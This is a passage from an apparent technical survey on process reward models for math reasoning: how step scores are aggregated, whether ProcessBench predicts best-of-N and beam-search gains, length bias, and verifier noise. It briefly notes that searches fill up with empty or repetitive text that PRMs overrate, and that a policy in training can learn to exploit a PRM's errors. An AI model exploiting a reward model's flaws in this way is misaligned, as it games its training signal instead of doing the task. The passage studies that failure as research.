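| Product | All step scores multiplied together | Every extra step below 1 lowers the score |
| Geometric mean | The *T*-th root of the product | Measures the typical step, whatever the length |
| Minimum | The lowest step score | Only the worst step counts |
| Average | The sum of the step scores divided by *T* | Good steps can outweigh a bad one |
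| Last step | The score of the final step | Earlier scores are ignored |

Some papers, including *MM-PRM* (2025), add the logarithms of the scores, which ranks solutions exactly as the product does.

Suppose the policy model writes two solutions to the pencil problem. The short one has three steps, including the faulty 120 − 45 = 85, and the PRM scores them 0.95, 0.60 and 0.92. The long one reaches the right answer in eight small steps, each scored 0.90.

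| Rule | Short, wrong solution | Long, correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Product | **0.52** | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | **0.90** |
| Minimum | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| Average | 0.82 | **0.90** |
| Last step | **0.92** | 0.90 |

The product ranks the wrong solution higher because eight slightly low scores reduce it more than one moderately low score does. If each score were the true probability that a step is correct, given the steps before it, the product would be the probability that the whole solution is correct, and the long solution's lower score would be justified. But if the PRM gives 0.90 even to steps that are almost never wrong, the product counts the same underestimate eight times. The result also depends on how the text is divided into steps. If the same reasoning were split into four longer steps, each scored 0.90, the correct solution would score 0.66 and rank above the wrong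 one.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because many good steps can offset one bad step. For example, a flawed eight-step solution with seven scores of 0.99 and one of 0.20 has a geometric mean of 0.81, slightly above the 0.80 of a correct three-step solution that scores 0.80 on every step. The product ranks the correct solution higher, by 0.51 to 0.19.

### Why the training labels matter

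Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to score a solution with a PRM: the last step's score, the product of the step scores and the minimum step score. They concluded that the last step's score suits PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum suits those trained on human or judge labels.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a score learned from Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of eventual success and so already takes the earlier steps into account. Multiplying such scores therefore counts the same information repeatedly. Suppose a correct solution opens in an unusual way that few completions carry through to the right answer, and its steps score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. A wrong solution with a familiar opening scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying the scores ranks the wrong solution higher (0.14 to 0.09), and so does taking the minimum (0.4 to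 0.3). Using only the last score ranks the correct solution higher (1.0 to 0.4). At the end of a solution there is nothing left to complete, so the Monte Carlo label records whether the answer is right. Under the last-score rule, the PRM in effect becomes an outcome reward model, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge departs from a PRM's purpose.

A PRM trained on human or judge labels can rightly give a high score to a final step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, as in the flamingo solution. Using only the last step's score then misses errors that the product or minimum of all the step scores would catch.

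The detailed results only partly support this account. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model. "Filtered" labels are those on which the Monte Carlo and judge methods agreed.

| PRM | Labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
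| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Filtered | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 |

Using only the last step's score is the worst rule for the three PRMs with human or filtered labels, as expected, but it is the best for only one of the four Monte Carlo PRMs with the 7B policy model and for none with the 72B one. Much of this shortfall is due to MMLU STEM, where last-step scoring often does badly. Without that set, it is the best rule for three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs with the 7B policy model and for two with the 72B one, though some of the leads are tiny.

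### One set of step scores, three rankings

Applying the same rule to every PRM can favour some PRMs over others. The first and fifth PRMs in the table have the same base model and differ mainly in their training data. The one trained on Monte Carlo labels leads by 0.7 points using only the last step's score, but the one trained on human labels leads by 0.6 or 0.7 points using the product or the minimum of the step scores. The human-label PRM's ProcessBench score is 27.6 points higher under all three rules, so the rule alone determines whether the benchmark ranks this pair correctly.

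The rule also affects the correlation between ProcessBench F1 and best-of-8 accuracy across all eleven PRMs in the Qwen comparison. The Spearman correlations below are calculated from the published averages.

| Policy model | PRMs | Product | Last step | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | All eleven | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 7B | Without the two new Qwen PRMs | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 72B | All eleven | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
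| 72B | Without the two new Qwen PRMs | −0.17 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With the 7B policy model and all eleven PRMs, the correlation is below the critical value of 0.618 when the step scores are multiplied and above it for the other two rules. Multiplying the step scores gives the lowest correlation in every row, largely because it helps the two RLHFlow PRMs, which have the lowest ProcessBench scores. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B ranks ninth when only the last step's score is used but ties for third when the scores are multiplied.

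Using the minimum step score brings the Qwen result much closer to the 0.83 that Ding and colleagues found with the same rule. But it explains little of the large difference between the two studies' results for EurusPRM-Stage2, because it raises that PRM's accuracy in the Qwen data only from 62.0% to 63.0%.

Some PRMs are much more sensitive to the rule than others. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested two PRMs on 500 MATH problems. Skywork-PRM-7B reached 83.0% with the minimum step score, 84.4% with the last and 85.8% with the average, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B stayed between 87.4% and 87.8%. The gap between the PRMs was 4.4 points with the minimum and 2.0 with the average. With weighted voting, it was at most 1.0. Liu and colleagues attribute the Qwen PRM's stability to its filtered labels.

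### How far the best rule carries over

The rule that performs best in one experiment may not do so in another, even with the same models. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested six rules with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 problem sets. They used the same policy model and *N* as the Qwen comparison.

| Rule | Average accuracy |
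|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7 |
| Minimum | 72.2 |
| Average | 72.1 |
| Product | 72.0 |
| Maximum | 68.8 |
| Sum | 67.6 |
| Majority vote, for comparison | 71.4 |

The first four do not differ significantly. On the six problem sets that both studies used, the product scored 1.7 points higher than the last step in the Qwen results but 0.9 points lower here. Differences this small between rules are therefore weak evidence about a PRM, and the same caution applies to the correlations above. Gadetsky and colleagues also found little difference for their PRM without human labels. The last step scored 0.1 points higher than the product with one policy model and 1.0 points higher with another.

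The maximum and the sum are clearly worse ways to combine step scores. A single high-scoring step gives a solution a high maximum even if other steps contain errors, and the sum rewards extra steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) and *GM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematics with images, also found that the maximum did poorly and that the average and the minimum did well.

For language models that use tools, the result can be the reverse. In *ToolComp* (2025), a PRM chose among 30 attempts at each task. Scoring each attempt by its maximum step score gave 60.3% accuracy, against 25.7% for the average, 23.7% for the minimum and 23.1% for the product. A model can still answer correctly after a failed tool call if it notices the failure and tries again, but the average and the minimum still penalize the failed call heavily. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in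 the run, when steps are more informative about the outcome.

### A test with one step removed

The product can favor a solution that leaves out a step. Deleting a step with score *s* divides the product by *s*, which raises it whenever *s* is below 1 and the other scores stay the same. In the eight-step pencil solution, deleting any step raises the product from 0.43 to 0.48 and leaves the geometric mean at 0.90. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if that step had the single lowest score. In practice, the PRM may give the remaining steps lower scores because one is missing.

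In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how often this changes the selection. The test used fixed pools of 32 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview to problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. Five of the seven scoring models were PRMs, and the other two were general reward models adapted to score partial solutions. Zheng deleted one necessary step from one solution without changing its final answer, rescored the shortened solution with the scoring model, and put it in the pool in place of another solution. Zheng then applied each rule again to select a solution.

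The product changed its selection more often than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and problem set. The average difference was 9.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 10.9, and 11 of the 14 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The size varied greatly:

| Scoring model | Problems | Changed with product | Changed with geometric mean |
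|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | GSM8K | 32.6% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | GSM8K | 24.1% | 9.6% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | MATH-500 | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH-500 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | GSM8K | 4.0% | 3.2% |

Neither difference for the Qwen PRM is significant. The product was also less stable than the minimum, by an average of 10.1 points, and less stable than the last step, by 12.7 points.

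The procedure was flawed because the shortened solution sometimes replaced the one a rule had selected, which forced the selection to change. Excluding those cases keeps 96% of the records and gives an average difference of 9.9 points. In the remaining cases, whenever the selection changed, it switched to the shortened solution, whose argument has a gap.

The deletion left the final answer intact, however, so the answer can still be correct when the selection changes. Zheng therefore also compared the two rules on the original pools, using 500 problems from each set and the Qwen PRM's scores.

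| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
| – both answers right | 107 | 149 |
| – both answers wrong | 8 | 54 |
| – only the product's answer right | 3 | 8 |
| – only the geometric mean's answer right | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy with the product | 89.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy with the geometric mean | 89.4% | 73.8% |

On MATH-500, the rules disagreed on 216 problems (43%), but one rule was right and the other wrong on only 13 of them. Answer accuracy therefore does not show most of the difference between two selectors.

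These results do not show that either rule is better. The 95% interval for the accuracy difference on MATH-500 runs from 0.8 points in favour of the geometric mean to 2.0 in favour of the product, so a useful advantage for the product remains possible. Human raters had no majority preference in 374 of 420 comparisons between solutions from unedited pools, including 137 of the 140 that involved the Qwen PRM. Zheng also withdrew an earlier best-of-8 analysis because its detailed records were missing, so the evidence does not cover that setting, which most published comparisons use.

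### Longer steps and higher scores

Multiplying step scores penalises solutions with more steps. PRMs can also be biased by the length of each step, which affects every rule for combining scores. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having a language model write wordier versions. The PRM gave the longer versions higher scores. Combined with the product, this bias would favour solutions written in a few long steps.

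They trained a second model to estimate how much of a score comes from wordiness, then subtracted that part and a small penalty per token. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each problem, and they chose the one whose lowest step score was highest. Averaged over MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258 tokens. The penalty alone raised accuracy only to 58.2%, so simply preferring short solutions helped little.

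A simpler version of the correction also raised the scores of two existing PRMs, a Qwen2.5-Math PRM from 59.5% to 61.7% and EurusPRM-Stage1 from 61.3% to 62.2%. This cut EurusPRM-Stage1's lead from 1.8 points to 0.5. Zheng and colleagues report that their method preserves a PRM's ability on ProcessBench. Selection can therefore improve without a matching rise in the benchmark score.

The direction of the length bias depends on the verifier. Liu and colleagues found that searches with RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B used nearly twice as many tokens as searches with its Mistral counterpart. They suggest that the cause is its training data, whose steps average 58 tokens, compared with 47 for the Mistral model. *LUCID* (2026) found the opposite bias when GPT-5-mini was prompted to act as a judge and under-rated computation steps, which tend to be the longest, by 14.6 percentage points.

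A PRM could also learn how to combine its step scores instead of using a fixed rule. The LCA method of Jia and colleagues comes close to this, but it changes both the training objective and the aggregation rule, so its lead in their comparison does not show how much the rule contributed.

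## Whether benchmark scores predict gains in beam search

Beam search requires much the same skill that ProcessBench tests, because the PRM has to give a wrong step a low score as soon as the policy model writes it. In best-of-N, a low score at the end of the solution works just as well. Benchmark scores might therefore predict search results better than they predict best-of-N results. The main evidence in mathematics, a February 2025 comparison of seven PRMs, supports this only roughly. ProcessBench scores separate the PRMs that guided searches well from those that guided them badly, but they predict differences among the good ones poorly.

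### Why a scoring error costs more in a search

Snell and colleagues used a beam search that keeps *N*/*M* of its *N* candidates each round and generates *M* continuations of each. They tried *M* = 4 and *M* = √*N*, with *N* up to 256, and allowed at most 40 rounds. They then chose among the finished solutions by a vote weighted by the PRM's scores. The search drops no candidates when *M* = 1, so it becomes best-of-N. When *M* = *N*, it is greedy because it keeps only one partial solution each round.

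Best-of-N uses a PRM to choose once, but beam search uses it to choose after every step and cannot recover a partial solution once it is dropped. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of dropping every partial solution that would have led to the right answer. The chance that at least one survives ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The survivors also resemble each other. With *N* = 4 and *M* = 4, the four finished solutions differ only in their last step, so a vote among them adds little.

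The PRM also has to score unfinished solutions. Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores and whether a solution ended with the right answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on other problem sets.

They then compared several searches with best-of-8 on their 23 problem sets, using the same policy model and PRM throughout.

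| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, four survivors, cumulative score | 71.9 |
| Beam search, four survivors, latest score | 71.8 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4 |

Despite this PRM's ProcessBench score of 73.5, beam search guided by it beat majority voting by only half a point. Beam search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but it generated many more tokens. Giving the greedy search 20 candidates per step instead of 6 did not help. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score anywhere in the tree, so it relies most on the scores of partial solutions. It did far worse than the others, partly because it finished fewer solutions.

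One remedy is to look ahead before scoring. Snell and colleagues had the policy model write up to three further steps from each candidate, then used the PRM's score at that later point. This should make the scores more accurate, but looking ahead *k* steps takes *k* + 1 times as much compute, and with equal compute this method generally did worse than the others. The GPRM of Zhang and colleagues needs similar extra compute.

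### Seven PRMs in the same searches

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu and colleagues tested seven open PRMs with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policy models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used problems from MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems. Most experiments used budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates. They compared best-of-N, beam search with *M* = 4, and diverse verifier tree search, a variant that splits the budget into separate beam searches so that the surviving candidates cannot all start the same way.

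They describe the MATH-500 results for two policy models in detail. The table lists their conclusions next to the ProcessBench scores from the Qwen comparison.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Base model | Search with Llama-3.1-8B | Search with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | Qwen | Improves with budget | Improves with budget |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | Qwen | Improves with budget | Improves with budget |
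| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | Qwen | Improves with budget | Improves with budget |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | Qwen | Improves with budget | Poor |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 31.5 | Mistral | Poor | Poor |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | Llama | Poor | Poor |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | Llama | Poor | Poor |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the three PRMs in the poor group sometimes did worse than majority voting. For both policy models, the PRMs that failed were exactly those with the lowest ProcessBench scores. If the scores were unrelated to search performance, this would happen by chance once in 35 times for each policy model. The two results are not independent, because most PRMs behaved the same way with both models. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B did poorly in these searches, as its benchmark score would suggest, even though it had done well in the Qwen team's best-of-8 test.

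However, the four PRMs that worked with Llama-3.1-8B all started from Qwen2.5-Math models, while the other three started from Mistral or Llama models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the base model matters. A stronger base model could improve both error detection and search without either causing the other.

### The fitted curve

Liu and colleagues also fitted a curve to the PRMs' results on MATH:

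*Y* = 7.66 log(*X*) + 44.31

*Y* is the accuracy with the PRM's help, and *X* is the PRM's "process supervision" ability. The citation for *X* is the Qwen team's paper on PRMs, which measures error detection by ProcessBench F1, so *X* is probably the F1 score on all of ProcessBench or on its MATH part. The text does not give the base of the logarithm, or the policy model, search method or budget used for the points. It also gives no correlation coefficient, confidence interval or other measure of fit.

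The base makes a large difference to the predictions.

| *X* | Predicted accuracy, natural logarithm | Predicted accuracy, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 60 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
| 75 | 77.4 | 58.7 |

With a natural logarithm, raising *X* from 30 to 60 adds 5.3 points and raising it from 60 to 75 adds 1.7. With base 10, the gains are 2.3 and 0.7 points. The natural logarithm is more likely because its predictions fit the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 66.4% on MATH-500 with majority voting and 80.6% with the best strategy that Liu and colleagues found. With base 10, the model's predicted accuracy would be below its majority-vote accuracy even if the PRM had a perfect score.

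Even with the natural logarithm, a gain of 1.7 points is hard to detect. If two PRMs lead to different outcomes on 50 of 500 problems, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.4 points. A developer comparing PRMs that score 60 and 75 could easily measure higher accuracy with the one that scores 60.

The curve also fits badly for two of the best PRMs. If *X* is the average ProcessBench F1, the curve predicts that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B will be 4.3 points ahead of Skywork-PRM-7B, but Liu and colleagues describe the two as very close in performance. Skywork-PRM-7B also used fewer tokens, so it is more efficient despite a benchmark score 31 points lower.

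### When the policy model changes

No single curve can fit all the policy models, because stronger models have less room to improve with a verifier. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. "Best strategy" is the most effective approach Liu and colleagues found for each policy model.

| Policy model | Single solution | Majority vote | Best strategy | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 29.2 |
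| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 4.6 |

The fitted curve fails for Qwen2.5-7B. Even at *X* = 100, it predicts 79.6%, less than the model reached by majority voting. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500 without search, so the choice of PRM could make little difference on this test with a policy model that strong.

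The best method also varied with the policy model and the PRM. Search did better than best-of-N with small policy models and worse with large ones. With policy models under 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, while with the 72-billion-parameter model best-of-N was better at every level of difficulty. Best-of-N usually did better with Math-Shepherd's PRM and the RLHFlow PRMs, and search did better with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs. A developer with a weak PRM or a strong policy model would therefore do better not to search, and would have little use for a benchmark that predicts search results.

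Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. Choosing every step with such a PRM can trap the search in a line of reasoning that looks good only locally. Snell and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2024 with a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4. The PRM was easy to exploit when PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, even in best-of-N, so they switched to Monte Carlo labels based on PaLM 2's own solutions. ProcessBench cannot reveal such a mismatch for a particular policy model unless the benchmark's solutions happen to resemble that model's.

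The choice of PRM can change the answer a search reaches, as one problem shows. Llama-3.1-8B had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B guiding the search, it answered 660, which contains a forbidden digit. When RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B was used instead, the model tried one number after another and reached the right answer, 2220, using almost three times as many tokens. Each PRM scored the final line of its own search at 0.81.

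Other cases in the paper show opposite kinds of scoring error. In one, a PRM gave only 0.53 to the step that correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2, and 0.46 to the final answer. In another, it gave 0.90 to a step that used the wrong side of a triangle for a sine, and even higher scores to the steps that built on it. The low scores could make the search permanently discard a correct line of reasoning. The high scores would waste part of the search budget, but the search could still succeed if a correct alternative survived alongside the wrong one. ProcessBench F1 does not distinguish the two errors by their effect on a search.

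### Steps that help the policy model

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, trained a verifier to judge how much a partial solution helps a model reach the right answer, instead of whether its steps are correct. They define the gain of a prefix, meaning the beginning of a solution, as

*g*(*x*, *p*) = *q*(*x*, *p*) − *q*(*x*, ∅)

Here *q*(*x*, *p*) is the chance that a model solves problem *x* when it continues from prefix *p*, and *q*(*x*, ∅) is its chance with no prefix. Suppose a small model solves the pencil problem in three of eight attempts on its own, and in six of eight when it continues from the first two steps. The gain of those two steps is 6/8 − 3/8 = 3/8. A step that only restates the problem would be correct but have a gain near zero.

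Zhou and colleagues estimated gains with six small language models, each of which wrote eight continuations per prefix. They put the gains on a common scale, averaged them, and turned them into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem. The Prefix Utility Model, the verifier trained on these comparisons, also did well in best-of-N and in policy training.

The comparison included three other verifiers trained from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One was an ordinary PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. CRM used the same data but was trained to connect partial solutions with the final outcome. PQM used the same prefixes as the utility model but was trained to estimate how promising each prefix is rather than how much it helps. The table gives beam-search accuracy on MATH-500 by the number of candidates per round.

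| Policy model | Verifier | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| | PQM | 42.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| | CRM | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| | Prefix Utility Model | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PRM | 66.4 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| | PQM | 65.6 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| | CRM | 67.6 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| | Prefix Utility Model | 71.8 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

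With Llama-3.1-8B and 100 candidates, the utility model's accuracy was more than three times the PRM's. The PRM's accuracy fell 20 points as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 100, far more than chance could explain on 500 problems. With Qwen2.5-3B on GAOKAO2023, a set of exam problems, the PRM's accuracy also fell, from 61.6% with 20 candidates to 42.3% with 100.

Poor training data cannot be the whole cause, because CRM was trained on the same data and improved with every increase in budget. The PRM was also the only one of the four that scored a partial solution by its lowest step. Under that rule, a harmless remark doesn't lower the score but a decisive step might, so a large search may fill up with remarks. Three examples in the paper fit this explanation, though they are not much evidence. For two easy problems, the PRM's search chose solutions of 478 tokens that repeated themselves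 after the answer, while the utility model's were 195 and 240 tokens long. For the third problem, the PRM's search chose 1,122 tokens of text with no final answer.

Zhou and colleagues' results help explain why a PRM can fail in a search, but they cannot show whether a step-error benchmark would have predicted the failure, because the paper reports no ProcessBench or PRMBench scores for any of the four verifiers.

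Beam-search results in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also favour verifiers that learn from outcomes. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy model, a verifier trained only on final answers stayed competitive, while a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse and varied more with the number of continuations. The paper's method, which combines both kinds of training, beat the outcome-trained verifier by 4.9% on MATH-500 and on a set of Gaokao problems when each surviving partial solution had twelve continuations.

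How useful a step is also depends on the model that continues from it. Zhou and colleagues found that small models of similar ability largely agreed on which prefixes helped, while models further apart in ability agreed less. A version of the utility model that gave more weight to the weaker models worked better with Llama-3.1-8B, and a version that favoured the stronger ones worked better with Qwen2.5-32B. A benchmark with one fixed label per step cannot represent this dependence on the model, so some differences in search results would remain even if the benchmark measured correctness perfectly.

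### When more candidates make the answer worse

The PRM's collapse at large budgets is an extreme case of a common pattern. Snell and colleagues found that beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On the easiest problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. On moderately hard problems it stayed ahead of best-of-N, and on the hardest ones no method achieved much. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. The PRM appears to have overrated both.

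*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares search with repeated sampling, in which the policy model writes more complete solutions. In one setting, a PRM-guided search led by over 20% with a single sample, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. In another, repeated sampling overtook a search guided by an outcome-trained verifier at 4 samples and led by about 20% at 32. Search lost by more on harder problems, whereas Snell and colleagues saw it lose on easy ones. The two studies used different policy models and verifiers, so it is unclear which pattern is more general.

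Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a statistical explanation. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate out of *n* is good, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The search picks the highest score, so the good candidate has to beat the luckiest of the *n* − 1 bad ones. On average, noise lifts the luckiest one by roughly σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest pool that should still be useful:

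*n̂* = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit grows quickly as the verifier improves, from 2.6 candidates when Δ equals σ to 8.4 when Δ is twice σ and 91 when it is three times σ. By this reasoning, a modest improvement in the verifier helps more than a much larger search.

To test the theory, Dalal and colleagues ran beam searches on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects from mathematics to medicine. MR-BEN is designed to test whether models can find errors in solutions, but here the policy models only answered its questions. The researchers guided one set of searches with Math-Shepherd's PRM and the other with perplexity, which is higher when the policy model assigns its own text a lower probability. A search of width *k* keeps *k* partial solutions and generates *k* continuations of each, so width 4 gives 16 candidates per round.

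| Policy model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The PRM helped all three policy models, but perplexity helped none of them. In 25 cases where the wider perplexity search lost a right answer, the wrong solution it chose had a consistently better perplexity score than the right one.

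Math-Shepherd's PRM looks much better here than in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, but the baselines differ. Dalal and colleagues compare the search with a single solution, not majority voting. They also stop at 16 candidates, because width 4 already took about a week on one GPU for each subject and random seed. The collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw with Math-Shepherd labels came at 100 candidates.

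The experiments show that the scorer's quality matters, but they do not confirm the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ and σ, so they could not calculate *n̂* in advance. They describe the limit as a cautious estimate of how far search is safe, and it can be very cautious. For example, if Δ equals σ, the formula implies that choosing among 16 candidates does harm. Yet under the same assumptions, the good candidate gets the highest score 26% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 6% of the time.

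Accuracy falls with pool size in this model only because the pool never contains more than one good candidate. If a quarter of the candidates are good and Δ still equals σ, enlarging the pool from 4 to 16 raises the chance of choosing a good one from 55% to 67%. Independent noise therefore doesn't explain why real searches get worse as they grow. Systematic errors are a more likely cause. If a PRM consistently overrates empty remarks, a larger pool is more likely to contain some, and the search will keep them.

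### What theory implies for imperfect verifiers

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, extend the analysis to searches with many steps. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. A greedy search fails as soon as one non-viable prefix outscores every viable one. With *w* survivors per round, *w* non-viable prefixes must do so in the same round, which makes failure rarer but still possible. Almost any prefix is technically viable, because a later step could correct a mistake, so the argument applies best to prefixes from which the policy model is unlikely to recover.

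Their remedy changes how the search uses the PRM's scores but not the PRM itself, so the PRM's benchmark score stays the same. The search keeps a set of candidates that balances high scores with variety, rather than just the top scorers, so that one overrated kind of text cannot fill the whole set. This improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. A published search result thus depends on the selection rule as well as the PRM, much as a best-of-N result depends on the aggregation rule.

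*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors that look harmless at each step can add up. In one example, a verifier slightly overrates every text that ends in a particular letter, and the resulting bias in the finished texts grows with the square root of their length.

Another of their examples is a verifier that is always one step late, giving each step the score that the previous step should have received. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, so the verifier doesn't help choose between them. Such a verifier would also do badly on ProcessBench, though the delay would matter much less in best-of-N. A beam search that keeps several candidates can partly recover, because the low score may remove the faulty line one round later.

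Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fall short even with a verifier that makes no errors. They also propose a method that can delete steps and return to an earlier point, so it can use information that appears later. They prove that this method keeps errors from accumulating under certain conditions. In tests on bracket sequences and short programs, it mostly outperformed simpler sampling but usually used more computation.

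### Searches outside mathematics

The strongest published correlation between a benchmark and search results comes from AI agents that work with images and web pages. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.981 between reward models' benchmark accuracy and the success of searches they guided on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks. The policy model, GPT-4o, solved 34% of the tasks without search. The searches used A\*, which keeps a list of states to explore and can return to one it passed over, so a low score does less damage than in beam search.

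The comparison covers only five reward models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to almost 1. The five range from the small Phi-3.5-vision to GPT-4o, and almost any test of general ability would probably rank them similarly. The result gives little information about PRMs of similar size and strength, which are the ones a developer would find hard to tell apart.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used prompted language models as judges to guide searches on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The judges scored partial answers against a list of criteria, and a stronger model graded the finished answers. When the search kept five of 20 candidates per round, Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical questions rose from 52.2 to 60.4 with one judge and to 66.0 with the other. On science questions, its score fell from 55.1 to 51.0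 and 54.8, and smaller searches did even worse. When the same two judges chose among complete answers in best-of-N, the chosen answers scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings.

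## Whether benchmark scores predict gains in policy training

During training, a policy model can learn to exploit a PRM's errors. The strongest evidence that benchmarks predict training results comes from a 2026 experiment with five verifiers, whose accuracy explained over 92% of the variation in the trained policies' performance. But that benchmark does not require verifiers to locate errors. In a comparison of two PRMs with known ProcessBench scores, training with the higher-scoring PRM produced the weaker policy.

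### How scores become a reward

Most of the studies below train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. For each problem, training repeats the same steps:

1. The policy model writes a group of solutions, often 16.
2. The verifier scores each of them.
3. The program compares each score with the group's average. The result, called the advantage, is positive for solutions that scored above average.
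4. The update makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

A PRM can give one judgment of the whole solution, an average of its step scores, or a separate reward for every step. Developers use these rewards alone or together with a check of the final answer.

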